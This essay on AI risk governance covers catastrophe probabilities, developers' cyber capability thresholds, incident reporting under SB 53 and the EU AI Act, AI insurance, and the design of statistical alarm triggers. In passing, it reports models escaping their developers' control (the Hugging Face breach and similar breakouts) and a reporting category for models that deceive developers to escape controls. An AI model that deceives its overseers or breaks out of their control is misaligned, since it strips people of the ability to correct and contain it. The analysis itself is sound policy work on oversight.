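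Even a fairly small probability of catastrophe can justify expensive precautions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS. A measure that costs $1 billion a year and removes the danger would pay for itself if the yearly probability were above 1%. But ruling out a yearly probability that high from the loss record alone would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

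For frequent harms, by contrast, analysts can pool many cases. If 1,000 hospitals each used an AI system for ten years without a certain kind of fatal error, the same formula would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the yearly probability of that error at each hospital. But if all of them used the same model and one bad update could make it fail everywhere on the same day, the hospitals would be closer to one case than to a thousand independent ones.

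Mistakes also do less damage when the harm is frequent and moderate. A regulator who notices a new kind of invoice fraud after 500 cases can still prevent the next 5,000, so waiting for data is reasonable if the data arrive quickly. Waiting is less reasonable for a disaster that kills thousands of people, because the first case may account for most of the harm.

### Damage thresholds in developers' safety policies

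The largest AI developers have published policies that set out how dangerous a model must be before they add safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording. The table gives the developers' cyber thresholds as of July 2026 and, for comparison, the definition of catastrophic risk in California's and New York's laws.

| Source | Threshold | What could show a crossing |
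|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with major cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A model of harm with and without AI |
| OpenAI, "High" | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Capability tests |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | Capability tests |
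| Anthropic | None for cyber | |
| State laws | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A loss record, if investigators can establish AI's role |

Only Google DeepMind's policy defines its threshold by harm, and the excerpt that Anterola and colleagues quote gives no dollar figure for "severe". They use the $1 billion in the state laws as a rough yardstick, although the laws apply that figure to a single incident and their own estimate is for a whole year. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to any paying customer, they estimate $67.9 billion in additional expected harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what general paid access would give them.

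Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. They also leave out AI's benefits to defenders. This omission matters because about 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where defensive AI is probably most mature. Without those three categories, the total would still be about $18 billion. They are confident only that the figure for open access exceeds $1 billion, and even this depends on their assumptions about how much AI adds to attacks.

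No one could check these figures against existing loss records. An extra $1 billion a year is 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline for global cybercrime, and Lukosiute and colleagues considered even a 20% rise undetectable in the totals. It is about 5% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, but those losses grew by more than $4 billion in one year from all causes.

Better records would not solve the problem, because expected harm is an average over possible outcomes. A model that creates a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster adds $1 billion a year in expected harm, but in 99 years out of 100 the record would show no loss from it.

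A single incident above $1 billion would be much easier to see. The cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy well over that amount, and estimates appeared within months. But that loss did not show up in insurance claims, and investigators would have to prove AI's role in a similar attack. Much of the cost of such attacks is lost production, which may not count as property damage under the laws.

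Capability thresholds are therefore the only ones that developers can check before anyone suffers a loss. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model after finding that the model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks.

A capability threshold can trigger safeguards only if a company's policy includes one. Anterola and colleagues compare how two models from April 2026 performed in an attack on AISI's simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as "High" and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in one evaluation and six of ten in a later one. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the later result triggered nothing under the policy, but Anthropic restricted the model anyway.

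They propose a common floor that would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole attack. So that one lucky success isn't enough, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose is above zero whenever there is at least one success. A single success would therefore still be enough, and the result would depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the floor in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. Requiring the lower end to exceed a small positive rate, such as 2%, would fix this.

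### What the reporting laws will collect

New laws will produce records that list AI as a cause of harm, which insurance claims and police files mostly do not. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that later rules can use. Whether the law provides that evidence depends on what companies have to report.

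The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report any other serious incident. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. So the reporting duty will probably yield little data before then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

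California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, and a law in Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. The definition has four categories, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

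The Hugging Face breach showed how narrow this requirement is. A state official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for minor intrusions, but a model's escape from its developer's control could warn of worse events. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it, and the purpose of a report is to get it investigated.

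California may widen the definition. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for broader incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. These proposals are not yet law.

Few people outside government will see the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's two streams of reports go to different bodies, and that no one is required to combine or publish them. Under California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services sends the legislature and the governor a report that leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Arnold and Llerena add that companies have to provide little more than a date and a short summary. That is enough to count incidents, but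 not to judge whether two of them had the same cause.

A developer may also not know that harm occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry". The developer can see a dangerous conversation but not the hospital admission that follows, and the hospital treating the patient can't see the conversation. A law that requires developers to report confirmed harm therefore relies on them for information that others are more likely to have.

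The first years of data will be almost useless for identifying trends. Reports will rise as companies learn what the law requires, and a wider definition can suddenly multiply them, as the REPORT Act did for reports of child sex trafficking. SB 53 could cause repeated breaks of this kind in the data because it directs a state department to recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025). It also lets members of the public report incidents, so publicity about one breach may prompt reports of others.

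Whenever California changes the definition of a reportable incident, it could keep its counts comparable with little extra work by marking which new reports would have qualified under the old definition. Suppose there are five reports in 2026 and 60 in 2027 under a broader definition. If only six of the 60 meet the old definition, the comparable increase is from five to six, which could easily be due to chance.

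### Insurance as a form of regulation

Insurers can reward caution without waiting for legislation. If a customer has a 1% yearly chance of losing $500,000, an insurer has to charge at least $5,000 a year to cover the expected loss. If a safeguard halves that chance, the insurer can take $2,500 off the price, which gives the customer a reason to adopt the safeguard before anything goes wrong. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) sees specialist insurers and start-ups moving into the gaps that larger insurers leave when they exclude AI risks.

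Insurance premiums could in principle be a leading indicator of harm from AI, because insurers set them for the coming year and can consider capability tests as well as past claims. At present, however, AI risk has hardly any observable price. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced and spread across existing policies. Competition also affects premiums, and cyber premiums fell for eight quarters while warnings about AI increased.

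Insurers, like everyone else, struggle to estimate the risk of rare disasters from past losses. According to Hinton's summary, RAND lists many companies' dependence on one underlying model as a way AI losses could accumulate. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays between $80 million and $120 million in most years and can price the risk from its own claims. If all the losses come from one model that fails once a century, the yearly average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years and $10 billion in the other. Ten years of claims would most likely show no losses, and an insurer that based its prices on them would go bankrupt when the model failed.

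EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear very high costs, so it is sensible for them to exclude AI from coverage. But exclusions also keep AI losses out of claims records, so the insurers will continue to lack data. State regulators could address this by requiring insurers to log every claim they reject under an AI exclusion, with its cause and approximate size.

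An exclusion is also an ambiguous warning. An insurer may exclude a risk because losses from it are rising or because nobody knows how to price it.

Lawsuits are not a good substitute for insurance claims. In the databases that RAND examined, 84% of public incidents with generative AI involved misinformation or deepfakes, but 60% of the lawsuits concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. An insurer that relied mainly on court cases would therefore learn little about fraud involving AI.

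AI Frontiers suggests adapting the US terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Under that programme, the government shares very large losses with insurers. A similar arrangement for AI could persuade insurers to offer cover and so continue to produce data. But if the government bears the worst losses, premiums will reflect only the remaining losses, so they will be least informative about catastrophes.

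### Designing a trigger

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, for which action to take on which evidence. It has to balance false alarms against late action, and the right balance depends on the action. Suppose a regulator receives ten reports a month of some fraud and expects that, once a decade, there will be a real rise of 20%. Each month of delay after the rise costs victims $2 million in avoidable losses. The table applies the exact expressions for the cumulative sum test to three alarm settings.

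| Average time between false alarms | False alarms per decade | Delay after a real rise | Cost of delay | Total if a false alarm costs $1 million | Total if it costs $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | 6 months | $12 million | $17 million | $162 million |
| 10 years | 1 | 12 months | $24 million | $25 million | $54 million |
| 50 years | 0.2 | 20 months | $40 million | $40 million | $46 million |

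The most sensitive setting is best if the response is an inquiry that costs $1 million, and the strictest is best if it is a restriction that costs $30 million when imposed by mistake. The regulator can use both, opening an inquiry when the running sum reaches a low threshold and considering a restriction only when the sum reaches a high one or the inquiry finds a cause. Arnold and Llerena recommend something similar for reporting, with broad categories for brief notices and narrow ones for burdensome disclosures.

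The best setting depends on the cost of delay. If each month of delay cost $20 million, the two-year and ten-year settings would be about equally good, even for the expensive restriction, and the strictest setting would be the worst. The calculation leaves out reporting delays, which would increase the figures in every row.

A trigger based on counting incidents cannot respond to dangers that produce none. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that some events should always lead to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed: help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control by the developer. They take the idea from international health rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control.

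They also want regulators to add up small incidents with a common cause. SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, so 40 attacks that each cost $30 million would fall below it, although together they cost $1.2 billion. EU rules already require banks and other financial companies to combine related computer failures in this way.

Some harms occur continuously, such as distress among chatbot users. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking in their conversations. A rule triggered by any single case would always be in force, so Gomez and colleagues suggest tolerating the usual rate and responding only to an abnormal change. The cumulative sum test can detect such a change, but it needs a fixed baseline and consistent definitions, and developers currently define these harms differently. A trigger based only on change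 would also miss harm that was already too high when monitoring began and stayed at that level, so the regulator should set a maximum acceptable level too.

Gomez and colleagues tried their eight criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. This illustrates how the criteria work, but it doesn't show how well they work because all ten incidents were already notable. A fair test would include hundreds of routine failures to see how many would set off a false alarm. Rating severity also required judgement. Neither the chatbot case nor a wave of sexual deepfakes reached the required level in any single category of harm, but the assessors escalated both after considering the incidents as a group.

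Regulators can use a rise in the kinds of loss that occur often as grounds to escalate their response, from an inquiry to a demand for data to a binding rule. Writing these steps down beforehand helps, because after a bad quarter people will be under pressure to blame whatever cause they already suspected.

If a regulator has acted on a capability test, later losses can help confirm or refute its reasoning. The regulator should say at the start what it expects and by when, for example that attempted break-ins will double within a year. It should count attempts as well as losses, since a successful measure will keep losses flat even if attempts rise.

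Loss data can also justify relaxing a measure, but only after the AI has done enough tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI agent causes a serious loss in fewer than one task in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks without such a loss. Those tasks must also resemble the ones the agent will do without the measure. If a rule requires human approval for every payment, a clean record under the rule is weak evidence of what would happen without it. The regulator could first lift the rule for a randomly chosen group of companies and compare their losses with those of companies still under it.

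A lack of losses does not show that a measure against rare catastrophes can be relaxed, because a decade without a catastrophe is likely whether or not the measure was needed. A regulator should relax such a measure when the danger itself has changed, for instance when an audit shows that new safeguards keep criminals from using the model, or when defenders have fixed the flaws the model could exploit.
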